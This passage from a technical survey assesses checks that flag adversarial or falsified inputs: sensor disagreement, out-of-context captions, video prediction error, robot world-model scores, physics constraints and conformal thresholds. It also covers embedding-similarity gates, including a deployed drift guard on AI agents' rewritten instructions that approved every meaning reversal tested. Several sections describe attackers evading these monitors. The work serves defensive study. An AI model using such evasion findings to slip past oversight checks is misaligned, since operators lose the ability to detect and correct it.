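| Detecting road users | Colour image, laser depth, stereo depth | 3.8% | 93.5%, 98.2%, 98.0% |
| Judging opinions in film reviews | Sound, video, text | 5.2% | 95.3%, 91.2%, 86.4% |
| Recognising actions in a kitchen | Video, motion, sound | 33.2% | 73.4%, 88.6%, 84.7% |

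The researchers attribute the differences to how much the sources overlap. The three views of a road largely repeat one another, whereas sound and motion in a kitchen often carry different information. When somebody stirs a pot silently, for example, the soundtrack contains nothing that could confirm the picture. A false-positive rate of 33% would make the network useless for rejecting inputs, but here a false alarm only reduces the weight of a good source. The kitchen model recognised 31.4% of actions in clean recordings, slightly more than an ordinary combined model, which recognised 30.2%.

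The network also did better in every test when it compared learned features than when it compared the final outputs of separate models for each source, such as the positions of detected cars. On the road scenes, using final outputs raised its false-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.1%.

The attackers in these experiments knew the defence and optimised their perturbations against the whole system, but average precision for cars stayed between 85.1% and 89.8%. They controlled one of the three sources, and Yang and colleagues left attacks on several sources at once to future work. Informed attackers did far more damage to the distance checks in *GeoDetect*, where they controlled the entire image.

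The sources are also less independent than the experiments suggest. The motion data in the kitchen recordings are calculated from the video, and the stereo depth map comes from camera images. The researchers perturbed each source digitally, one at a time, but someone tampering with the scene in front of the camera would probably change two of the three sources at once.

Some checks compare several interpretations of a single camera image. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used a network that estimates the distance and object type at every pixel. The outlines of objects should line up across the photograph, the distance map and the object map, and a perturbation tends to misalign them. The check flags an image if at least two of the three pairs of outlines match poorly. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, it detected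 up to 100% of attacked images, depending on the strength of the perturbation. This is good evidence that an attacker finds it hard to control several outputs of a network at once. But all three sets of outlines depend on the same camera, so a realistic dummy in the road could make them match.

### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares the images from a car's cameras with one another and with each camera's previous frames. The work used three attacks on the cameras in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first blurs the picture by using sound to disturb the image stabiliser. The second uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture. The third adds small digital perturbations that make object detectors detect objects that are not there.

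The driving systems also had a laser scanner, which the attacks did not alter, but they still failed. With continuous blur, the driving score of one system fell from 100 to 0.13. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Attacking only about two frames per second was enough to cause collisions.

AD² takes the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras, whose fields of view overlap. A small network turns each of the six images into 64 numbers. One transformer then compares the cameras, and another compares the two moments, a twentieth of a second apart. A final layer labels the current frames as normal or as one of three attacks. AD² learns this comparison from labelled examples, whereas other checks use a model that predicts the next frame to judge consistency over time.

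After training on 11,210 samples from one simulated route, AD² classified all 4,450 samples from another without error, identifying every attack correctly and raising no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. The best competing method, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate and raised false alarms on 2.5% of normal samples. A simple sharpness measure raised them on 10.2%.

A test with no false alarms in 1,780 samples is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, by the usual 95% limit for independent samples. At 20 frames per second, that rate would produce one false alarm about every 30 seconds. A car that made an emergency stop each time would be undriveable, so a much longer test would be needed to show that the rate is low enough.

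The perfect score is also weak evidence that comparing views exposes the attacks. The attacks altered the images from every camera, and in some samples they altered both frames, which left no clean image for comparison. A clean frame followed by an attacked one is labelled an attack, but the reverse order is labelled normal. The two frames differ by the same amount in either order, so AD² has to recognise what an attacked frame looks like, and the same three attacks appeared in its training and test data.

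None of the attackers knew about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require very precise sound or interference patterns, which background noise would make hard to produce. This argument is plausible for the two physical attacks but does not apply to the digital one.

### Genuine photographs under the wrong captions

An image-caption pair can be false even if neither part has been altered. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali and English test collection, distinguishes forgeries from out-of-context images, which are authentic photographs whose captions place them in a different setting. According to figures cited in *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025), out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined in 2023.

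The most widely used test comes from Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*. They started with photographs and captions from the BBC, *The Guardian*, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post*, and searched for a convincing wrong photograph for each caption. They used four methods:

- finding the photograph whose content best matched the caption
- taking the photograph from a story with a similar caption
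- finding the same person on another occasion
- finding the same kind of place during another event

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the searches returned images of a flood in New York and a Chilean road destroyed by an earthquake. The caption and the image had to come from stories at least 30 days apart, and the two stories' captions could not share any names, except when the search was for a person.

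In Luo and colleagues' dataset, each caption appears once with the right photograph and once with a wrong one, so a model can't identify the mismatches from the text alone. Earlier datasets created mismatches by changing the names in the captions. To show that these changes can be detected without the images, Luo and colleagues trained a model only on the names in one such dataset. It scored 90% on a test about people and 96% on a test about places, compared with 93% and 76% for the original system, which also used images.

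They also used CLIP to remove easy cases. In half of the remaining examples, the wrong photograph matches the caption c at least as well as the right one:

$$\operatorname{sim}(E_I(x_{\text{wrong}}),E_T(c))\ \ge\ \operatorname{sim}(E_I(x_{\text{right}}),E_T(c))$$

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The test is designed so that unmodified CLIP, given a caption with the right photograph and a wrong one, picks the right one exactly half the time. When the wrong photographs were chosen at random, it picked the right one out of five 97% of the time. CLIP is very good at telling a flood from a football match, but this doesn't help it tell one flood from another.

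Training CLIP on the task helped only a little. On a test set that mixes the four kinds of mismatch, it correctly classified 70.1% of the true pairs and 50.4% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60.2%. VisualBERT, a model that processes image and text together, reached 58.6% after training on news photographs.

A better encoder could use more of the details in a photograph, such as the language on a sign or the season, but it still couldn't detect every false caption. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a system for detecting rumours, gives the example of a genuine flood photograph with a false place and date. If nothing in the picture shows where or when it was taken, no check of the picture and caption alone can determine whether the caption is true.

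*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis et al., 2026) describes a post that claimed to show an American congresswoman at a terrorist training camp. The photograph dated from 1978, and the politician the post seemed to refer to was born in 1982. Disproving the claim required both dates, neither of which was in the post.

People also need this outside knowledge. Tonglet and colleagues gave six students 30 news photographs with 90 captions, 68 of them false. They also gave the students one more caption for each photograph and told them it was false. The students' majority verdicts were right for only 34% to 39% of the 90 captions, because they accepted most of the false ones. Half of the students then saw a summary, produced by the researchers' system COVE, of where, when and why each photograph was taken, and their accuracy rose from 34% to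 86%.

### Searching for evidence

Recent systems look for the missing context on the web. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection*, search for other copies of the photograph and give their captions to a model that processes images and text. It reached an accuracy of 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 60.2% for CLIP. However, a larger model's accuracy fell from 91.1% with the captions and a list of things identified in the photograph to 65.3% when the researchers added the results of an image search for the caption.

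COVE searches for the photograph, uses CLIP to match it with Wikipedia entries, and generates descriptions of what is visible. A language model, Llama 3, uses the results to work out the photograph's source, date, place, purpose, people, objects and event. COVE then compares the caption with these details.

Tonglet and colleagues also tested their system and three earlier ones on 624 images from real misinformation, most of them from East Africa and South Asia. Each image was paired with the false caption that fact-checkers had refuted and a true caption that GPT-4 wrote from their findings. Half of the captions in each test were true, so guessing would score 50%.

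| System | NewsCLIPpings | Real misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| The same, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% |

On real misinformation, COVE flagged 83% of the false captions but also 67% of the true ones, while AITR missed three-quarters of the false captions.

Part of the explanation is that sources are easier to find for NewsCLIPpings than for real-world cases. Its photographs come from large news sites, and Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that a search often finds the original article or a near copy. A system then only has to check whether the wording matches. COVE used simple matching rules of this kind to catch 35.5% of the false captions in one NewsCLIPpings sample, before analysing what the captions meant.

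The last row of the table suggests that checking a caption against the facts is fairly easy once the facts are known. This test is partly circular, because GPT-4 wrote the true captions from the same facts. But the false captions were real-world examples, and COVE detected 92% of them when given the true context.

In a sample of COVE's mistakes on real misinformation, CLIP caused a third by matching photographs to irrelevant Wikipedia entries. No such errors appeared in the sample from NewsCLIPpings, where most photographs have Western settings.

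Papadopoulos and colleagues built a more realistic collection from 5,704 posts on X, using the notes that X's users attach to misleading posts. Their system, TRENT, uses CLIP to embed the image, the text and excerpts from news articles, and then compares the image with the text and each of them with the articles. To compare two vectors u and v, it joins four vectors into one:

$$[\,u;\ v;\ |u-v|;\ u\odot v\,]$$

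The third part holds the difference between each pair of entries and the fourth holds their product, so a classifier can learn which differences are contradictions. TRENT outperformed several commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

The search found no relevant evidence for 919 of the posts (16%), and 49.9% of the articles it did find were published after the post. A check made when a post first appears cannot use those later articles, and false stories tend to concern recent events.

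The independence assumption also applies to retrieved evidence. *SAFE-MR* notes that retrieved pages may repeat the claim under investigation. Ten websites that copied the same false caption count as only one source.

### Two sensors that agree on a false object

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attack that makes a car's camera and laser scanner both register the same nonexistent object. They added a false car or pedestrian to 400 KITTI scenes, aligning its image in the camera data with its shape in the laser data, and ran a trained object detector on the combined data. They counted the attack as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the intended place with confidence above 0.5.

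The detector accepted the false object in 342 of the 400 scenes, or 85.5%. It accepted 176 of 200 false cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56, just above the cut-off.

The experiment does not show how much the agreement between the sensors mattered. Khan and Hasan did not report a comparison in which they altered only one sensor. Their detector, PointPillars, was designed for laser data alone, so the false laser data might have been enough to fool it. The system also did not check whether the sensors disagreed, so the experiment did not test whether matching false data could evade such a check. The experiment ran entirely in software, whereas a physical attacker would have to keep two false signals aligned with each other and with a moving car, in changing light.

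A check for disagreement cannot, by definition, detect forged views that agree. An attacker who forges matching views removes the trace of the manipulation but keeps its effect, contrary to the third premise. Adding a genuine third sensor may not help, because an odd-one-out network could identify it as the one that disagrees and ignore it.

An attacker may not need to coordinate two signals. Khan and Hasan cite earlier studies in which a single physical object, such as a 3D-printed shape, interfered with both the camera and the laser scanner. Whoever publishes a false story normally controls both the photograph and the caption, because they choose one and write the other. An attacker can also perturb an image until its embedding matches that of an unrelated text or sound.

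### Protected sensors and independent sources

One response is to make the sensors tamper-proof. Cars that exchange warnings by radio already have a similar protection, a digital signature on each message. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, Medam (2026) presents a design without experiments and explains that the signature proves a registered vehicle sent the message and keeps outsiders from inserting their own, but doesn't prove that the message is true. A hijacked car can therefore sign a false report that it is braking hard.

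A tamper-proof camera has the same limit. It would stop the digital perturbations in the odd-one-out experiments, because nobody could alter the image after the camera recorded it, but it would still faithfully record a false object in the road.

Another response is to add sources that the attacker does not control. In Medam's design, a car compares the position in each message with readings from its own laser scanner, radar and cameras. If the result is doubtful, the car passes the message to a roadside computer that also receives data from other vehicles. The computer accepts a suspicious warning if at least one independent vehicle has observed the same hazard, and otherwise drops it. This could expose a false object that only one car's sensors register.

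But two hijacked cars could confirm each other's reports, and so could one attacker posing as several vehicles if the system failed to spot the false identities. The rule can also suppress true warnings. If only one car has seen a fallen tree on an empty road and its message looks unusual, the computer drops the message because no other vehicle can confirm it. When bad weather blocks a car's own sensors, the car has nothing to compare the messages with, and Medam's design sends all position reports to the roadside computer.

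Extra sources also create more chances for harmless disagreement. With k sources there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three sources form 3 pairs and six form 15. If each pair disagrees by accident 1% of the time, a check that flags any disagreement could have an FPR of up to 3% with three sources and 15% with six. Falsifying one of six sources can make five pairs disagree, so a check could require several disagreements before raising an alarm. This works only if most of the sources capture the same things, and the sound, motion and video in the kitchen recordings often did not.

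## Prediction error as a sign of impossible or altered data

If a model predicts what a camera will record next, a check can flag recordings that differ too much from the prediction, without needing a second view. The same method applies to any data that change in a regular way, such as readings from a gas sensor. In principle, it could also expose a false object that appears consistently in the data from two sensors, since the object would still have to move like a real one to escape detection.

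### Predicting features instead of pixels

An autoencoder reconstructs its input, whereas a predictive model has to fill in data it has not received. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable detail. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* gives the example of a suburban street, where a pixel-based model may focus on moving leaves and miss the colour of a traffic light. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, therefore predicts learned features instead of pixels.

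V-JEPA consists of two encoders and a predictor. During training, one encoder, f, receives a video with large blocks hidden, while the other, g, receives the whole video. From f's features, the predictor p has to work out g's features for the hidden blocks. Training minimises the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\|\,p(f(V_{\text{visible}}))-g(V)_{\text{hidden}}\,\|_1$$

The weights of g are a slowly moving average of the weights of f. The objective rewards predictable features, which makes it better suited to detecting impossible events than faint noise.

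To score a new video, the operator hides the future instead of random blocks. The model receives C frames and predicts the features of the next M. The error at time t is the "surprise":

$$S_t=\|\,p(f(V_{t:t+C}))-g(V_{t:t+C+M})_{\text{future}}\,\|_1$$

If the predicted features are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and the observed ones are (0.3, 0.1, 0.1), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. A video's score is the average or maximum surprise over all starting times. The term "surprise" comes from developmental psychology, where researchers measure how long infants look at impossible events.

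The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA does not properly encode uncertainty. When a car approaches a fork in the road, the past frames do not determine which way it will turn, so the error may be large whichever way it goes. The TabPFN-based table check divided each prediction error by the spread expected at that point, but V-JEPA's score has no such correction.

### Matched pairs and single clips

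*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's prediction error reveals impossible events. The tests used pairs of videos that differ in one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen reappears. On IntPhys, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel, it was higher in 66% and 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks.

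A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still chose correctly in more than 70% of IntPhys pairs for every kind of event. But accuracy on GRASP and InfLevel remained close to chance for violations that involved contact between objects, such as one object passing through another.

An input check receives a single video, without a matched one for comparison. For IntPhys events in which an object vanished or appeared, the impossible video's average surprise was about 0.008 higher than that of its matched possible video. The standard deviation among the possible videos was 0.016, twice that difference, so an effect that is clear in a matched pair is easy to miss in a single video.

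Garrido and colleagues found that the maximum surprise works better for single videos, because it depends less on how complicated the rest of the scene is. On a larger IntPhys test set, it gave an AUROC of 0.81 for vanishing or appearing objects, 0.78 for shape changes and 0.70 for interrupted paths. People scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.62 on the same tasks. When the event happened behind an obstacle, V-JEPA's AUROC for interrupted paths fell to 0.56.

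The result also depended on the simple scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with realistic lighting, moving cameras and longer periods with objects out of sight. V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the old test to 53.8% on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%, and people reached 96.4%. One reason, Garrido told Quanta Magazine, is that V-JEPA 2 can process only a few seconds of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from young children's head-mounted cameras also had limited success on IntPhys 2.

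A model may rank a pair correctly because of prediction error unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the time and place of each violation and compared the error there with the error over the whole predicted clip. For one V-JEPA model, the two measures produced opposite rankings for 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). This model was at an early stage of training and ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly by either measure, so some disagreement is unsurprising. A clearer case is a model that ranked about 80% of the pairs about continuous motion correctly by total error. It ranked only 54% correctly by error at the violation, so most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the clip.

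### A ball, a platform and a gap

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) separates physical possibility from motion. In its computer-generated clips, a ball drops towards a small platform, which is either solid or split by a gap under the ball. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or falls past it.

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball falls past |
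|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

The stopping ball's path is the same in both settings, and so is the falling ball's. If the error measured physical possibility, it would be higher for the fall in one setting and for the stop in the other, whereas if it measured only motion, it would be higher for the same path in both.

The researchers varied the ball's size, colour and position and the camera angle to create 256 configurations. They rendered each configuration in all four combinations and with three colour treatments, making 3,072 clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames, which end shortly before the ball reaches the platform, and predicted the features of the other 36. A stop and a fall in the same setting have identical first 12 frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and any difference in error comes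 from the later frames.

The mean error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the gap and on the solid platform. Stopping was impossible only over the gap, so impossible clips had a mean error 0.0069 higher than possible ones there, but 0.0067 lower on the platform. A predictor that continued the fall would produce this pattern, although the experiment did not test that explanation. Xu and Cai had suggested that movement might explain why some possible events have larger errors, but here the ball that moved less had the larger error.

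Hristov and colleagues then chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on 24 other configurations and applied it to the 256. The table shows the results for clips with unaltered colours.

| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 0.083 |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 0.882 |
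| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 0.499 |

Testing only over the gap would have made the check look useful. On the solid platform, reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.917, but the reversed score would fail over the gap. An operator who does not know which setting applies cannot tell whether to reverse the score.

In videos from Physion++, a collection of simulated physical interactions, repeating a single frame throughout a short clip raised the mean error above that of the original, while shifting the colours or darkening the picture throughout the clip lowered it. A fixed threshold might therefore flag a motionless scene and miss a change in colour. In this test, the encoder processed the future frames along with the past ones, so the results may not hold for predictions made from past frames alone.

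The ball experiment used one family of artificial scenes, and real videos could give different results. It is still strong evidence against treating a high error as a general sign of impossibility, because the design removed the usual alternative explanations and the error was then higher for the possible scene than for the impossible one in half of the cases.

### Physical information that the error hides

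The encoder's features may contain physical information that its error score does not reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained linear classifiers on V-JEPA 2's frozen features to separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2, and tested them on new scenes. The classifiers were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained on a pixel-predicting model's features scored 49.2%, and those trained on simple colour and motion statistics scored 50.0%. Appearance was far easier to classify from V-JEPA 2's features, with 97.7% accuracy in identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a video had received.

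A classifier can give extra weight to the few features that carry physical information, whereas the error score adds up the misses in all of them. Suppose one feature follows motion and is off by 0.9 after a stop and by 0.4 after a fall. Another follows physical support and is off by 0.2 after an impossible event and by 0 after a possible one. The total errors are then:

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball falls past |
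|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Gap | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

The total is higher for stopping than for falling in both settings, as V-JEPA 2's error was, although the support feature alone would classify all four cases correctly.

The researchers tested the classifiers and measured the error on different videos, so they did not show both effects in the same clips. An accuracy of 58% is also far too low for an input check. It shows only that a better score might exist, and finding one would require labelled examples of impossible events.

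In a robot, a predictor can also use the robot's intended movement. Hristov and colleagues tested three such models and found that the error rose when they supplied the opposite of the actual movement. A check could in principle use this to detect a camera image that does not match the robot's commands. But in two of the models, one colour change raised the error about 16 and 6 times as much as the wrong movement did.

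### Checking a robot's predicted future

Some robots choose their actions by predicting what will happen. A planner may compare the predicted results of several movements, and a safety gate may stop the robot if the prediction looks bad. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) studied attacks that corrupt these predictions by slightly altering the camera image. They also proposed checking the predictions before a planner or gate relies on them.

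The predictive model they tested generates a future by starting with noise and removing it in steps. At each step, its denoiser estimates how the current version should change to become more like a natural future. The check applies the denoiser to the finished prediction z at three low noise levels t and averages the size of its output over the predicted frames k:

$$s(z)=\operatorname{mean}_{t,k}\,\|v_t(z)_k\|$$

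Here vₜ is the denoiser's output. A future unlike those the model learned from should need a larger change. The check requires no extra training and no clean copy of the image.

The score separated clean from attacked predictions with an AUROC of 0.89 at the weakest of three attack strengths and 1.00 at the other two. Simple measures of the size of the predicted features did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues then let the attacker try to lower the score as well as spoil the prediction. The damage in the table is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked predictions.

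| Weight the attacker gives to evasion | Damage | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The attacker that put the most weight on evasion lost 77% of the damage. At a weight of 2, however, the attacker kept 56% of the damage, and the AUROC was already well below chance. The table partly supports the third premise, because evasion made the attack less damaging, but it does not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot evade the check without giving up the attack.

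The experiments were also very small. The detection test covered eight simulated tasks and the evasion test covered four. An AUROC of 0.06 results when one of 16 pairs is in the right order, so the evasion test probably compared four clean predictions with four attacked ones. Samples this small can be misleading. In a related experiment, a safety gate based on the denoiser had an AUROC of 1.00 in a pilot with a sample of three, but 0.771 with a sample of 179. Attacks on that gate also reduced the robot's effective success rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the false-positive rate. Triggering the alarm may be enough for an attacker who only wants the robot to stop.

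A signal of this kind works here, although V-JEPA 2's error failed with the falling ball. Chen and colleagues argue that the attack leaves a trace because the attacker aims for a large change in the prediction, and a large change in an arbitrary direction nearly always produces a prediction unlike any natural future. Attacks that push an image's features off the surface of normal data leave a trace in a similar way. An attacker could avoid this by steering the prediction towards another natural future, but when Chen and colleagues tried this, it had only a limited effect.

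The check also has an easier task. V-JEPA's surprise measures the difference between a prediction and what is observed, so anything hard to predict adds to it. The denoiser's score measures only how closely a prediction resembles the futures that the same model learned to generate. An impossible fall can resemble those futures, and the robot experiments did not include one. They also did not test whether new lighting or an unfamiliar room raises the score, which would affect how many false alarms the check causes in use.

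### Laws that the data must obey

If the relevant law is known, a check can test whether the data obey it without relying on an encoder to have learned it. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. A learned model of the street network predicts each hour's counts and estimates the number of people on every street, although only 1.18% of the street segments have a counter.

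The law is that people do not appear or vanish at a junction, except through places such as building entrances and stations. If 100 people walk into a junction in an hour, 70 walk out and 20 enter a station there, the estimate leaves 10 people unexplained. The score adds this to the ordinary prediction error:

$$z(t)=(y-\hat y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\hat y)+\lambda\,\|r\|^2$$

The first part is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the reported counts y and the predicted counts ŷ. The vector r holds the number of unexplained people at each junction, and λ sets how much weight r gets.

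The researchers simulated attackers who knew the model and its threshold, and who falsified counts to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without triggering an alarm. An attacker who controlled one counter could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic if the check used prediction error alone, and 4.3% if it also used the law. With 20 counters, adding the law reduced the misplaced share only from 62.8% to about 51%, because an attacker with many counters can invent a flow of people that nearly obeys the law.

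The benefit came more from the law than from knowing which counters are close together. When the attacker controlled five counters, the law cut the worst damage by 39%. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the street map with links between nearby places, the reduction was only 9%, although the check still detected simpler attacks well. These figures depend on one method of searching for attacks, and a better search could find more damaging ones. Detection was also slow. Against the informed attacker with five counters, the median delay was 64 hours with the law. Without it, the attack in the median run was not detected within a week.

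*Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (Zhou, Minami and Yoshikawa, 2026) describes a similar check for an array of twelve gas sensors. A network estimates the concentrations of water and ethanol vapour and reconstructs the signals that those concentrations should produce. Equations for how gas enters each sensor's coating, and how the coating then deforms, constrain the results. An artificial offset or loss of sensitivity in one channel caused a mismatch between its measured and reconstructed signals, which also identified the faulty channel. Deleting or replacing part of a recording made the estimates violate the equations. A network without the equations estimated the concentrations about as accurately, so the equations mainly made it possible to check the estimates.

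### Conformal calibration

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set their threshold by conformal calibration, a version of the quantile recipe that comes with a guarantee. With n clean scores and a target rate of α, the threshold is the score with this rank, counted from the smallest:

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 clean scores and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the score of a new clean input is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is between 96 and 100, which has a probability of 5%.

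The guarantee limits only false alarms, and it holds for any score, however badly the model predicts. Random scores would also give an FPR of 5%, but they would catch only 5% of attacks. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so a particular set of 99 scores might give an FPR of 3% or 8%. The false alarms may also all occur on one kind of input. An FPR of 1% requires at least 99 clean examples, and an FPR of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

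The guarantee lapses when new clean data differ systematically from the old. The Melbourne threshold came from the second half of 2022, and the test covered the next two years. With a target of 1%, the actual FPR was 2.4%. The team therefore also used an adaptive version, which recalculates the threshold from recent scores and adjusts the rate αₜ that it aims for every hour:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\rho\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

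Here errₜ is 1 if the check raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and ρ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With a target of 1%, an alarm lowers αₜ by 0.99ρ, which raises the threshold, and each quiet hour raises αₜ by 0.01ρ. The changes cancel out when there is one alarm per 100 hours. This brought the FPR to 1.1%, or about one false alarm every four days, but the guarantee now applies to the long-run average rather than to each new input.

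The pandemic was a harder test because pedestrian counts in Melbourne fell by about a factor of ten from March 2020 without any attack. In the first month, the ordinary conformal threshold flagged 68% of hours and the adaptive one flagged 42%. The adaptive threshold recovered after 19 days and the ordinary one after 88. A sudden fall everywhere looks the same in the counts whether people stay at home or somebody falsifies the data, so any threshold that avoided these false alarms in the first days would also have missed a real attack of the same form.

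The adaptive update rule cannot distinguish a false alarm from a true one, so it treats both as errors. If an attack kept causing alarms, the threshold would rise until alarms became rare again, and the recent scores used for calibration would increasingly come from falsified data. The non-adaptive version avoids this problem if nobody has tampered with its calibration data.

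## Text similarity and reversed meaning

Unlike a check on video, which compares the recording with a prediction, a check on text usually compares it with another text that the operator already trusts. For example, when an AI agent rewrites its instructions during a long task, software can embed the original and new versions and raise an alarm if their cosine similarity is too low. The check treats similar embeddings as a sign that the two texts agree.

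### One score for four decisions

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines text-similarity checks in a deployed agent system and in common software libraries for building on language models.

| Check | Decision | Similarity that counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in the deployed system | Is this still the same instruction? | 0.60 |
| Answer grader in LlamaIndex | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
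| Redundancy filter in LangChain | Does this document repeat another? | 0.95 |
| Semantic cache | Can a stored answer serve this question? | 0.80 |

Frias also read the code of eleven other possible examples from a keyword search and found that nine were real. Their thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, so developers evidently disagree on how similar two texts must be to count as the same.

A semantic cache saves the cost of running a language model twice on similar questions. It stores each question k with its answer, and returns that answer to a new question q if

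$$\cos(E(k),E(q))\ge\tau$$

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer such caches on their cloud platforms. They point out that the similarity score compares two questions, whereas the user needs the stored answer to be right. If the cache wrongly holds "the Matterhorn" as the tallest mountain in the Alps, a user who asks the identical question gets that wrong answer with a similarity score of 1.

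A threshold also fails when the scores are in the wrong order. Suppose a harmless rewording of a stored question scores 0.90 and a question that needs a different answer scores 0.95. Every threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second. *TweakLLM* (2025) measured this effect on pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about one reused answer in ten was wrong. With a threshold of 0.97 and a second model to re-rank the matches, the share of wrong answers fell to 3%, but the cache found matches for only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered.

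### A guard that approved everything

The deployed drift guard was meant to catch changes of meaning in instructions. Frias tested it on 56 such changes, and it flagged none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug. The two versions had a similarity of 0.9608, and the guard flags only scores below 0.60. It also passed all 15 faithful rewordings, so its balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

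The threshold was too low, since none of the 56 changes scored below 0.832. Raising it would not have fixed the guard, because the faithful rewordings scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the range for the altered instructions. Even when Frias used the test answers to choose the best threshold, balanced accuracy was 57.3% on one set of texts and 55.0% on the other.

Negations gave an AUROC of 0.433 on the first set and 0.442 on the second, and two other kinds of change scored lower. Changed quantities and units gave 0.160 and 0.067. Changes that weakened an obligation, such as "must" to "should", gave 0.000 and 0.125. The 0.000 means that every weakened instruction in the first set scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewording did.

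The library checks made similar errors on Frias's test texts. Depending on the encoder, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, and the redundancy filter discarded 20% to 90% of the documents that contradicted the one it kept. Frias looked at the test suites of four of the libraries and found no case in which two texts share their wording but require opposite decisions, which may be why nobody had noticed the errors.

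### Why reversals look alike

A reversal usually changes one word, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly all of them. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the sets of words A and B in two texts:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three of their five distinct words, so their index is 0.6. "Do not give the trial medicine" means the same as the first instruction but shares only "the" with it, one of nine distinct words, so their index is 0.11. In Frias's texts, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full paraphrases about 0.06. A score that mostly follows wording will therefore wrongly rank reversals as more similar than paraphrases.

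In one example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), eight of nine recent encoders rated the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The ninth scored them equally. One encoder gave 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. In a larger test, using paraphrases that people had rated as nearly equivalent, eight encoders rated the paraphrase as closer 77% of the time on average. The remaining 23% is a very high error rate for a safety check.

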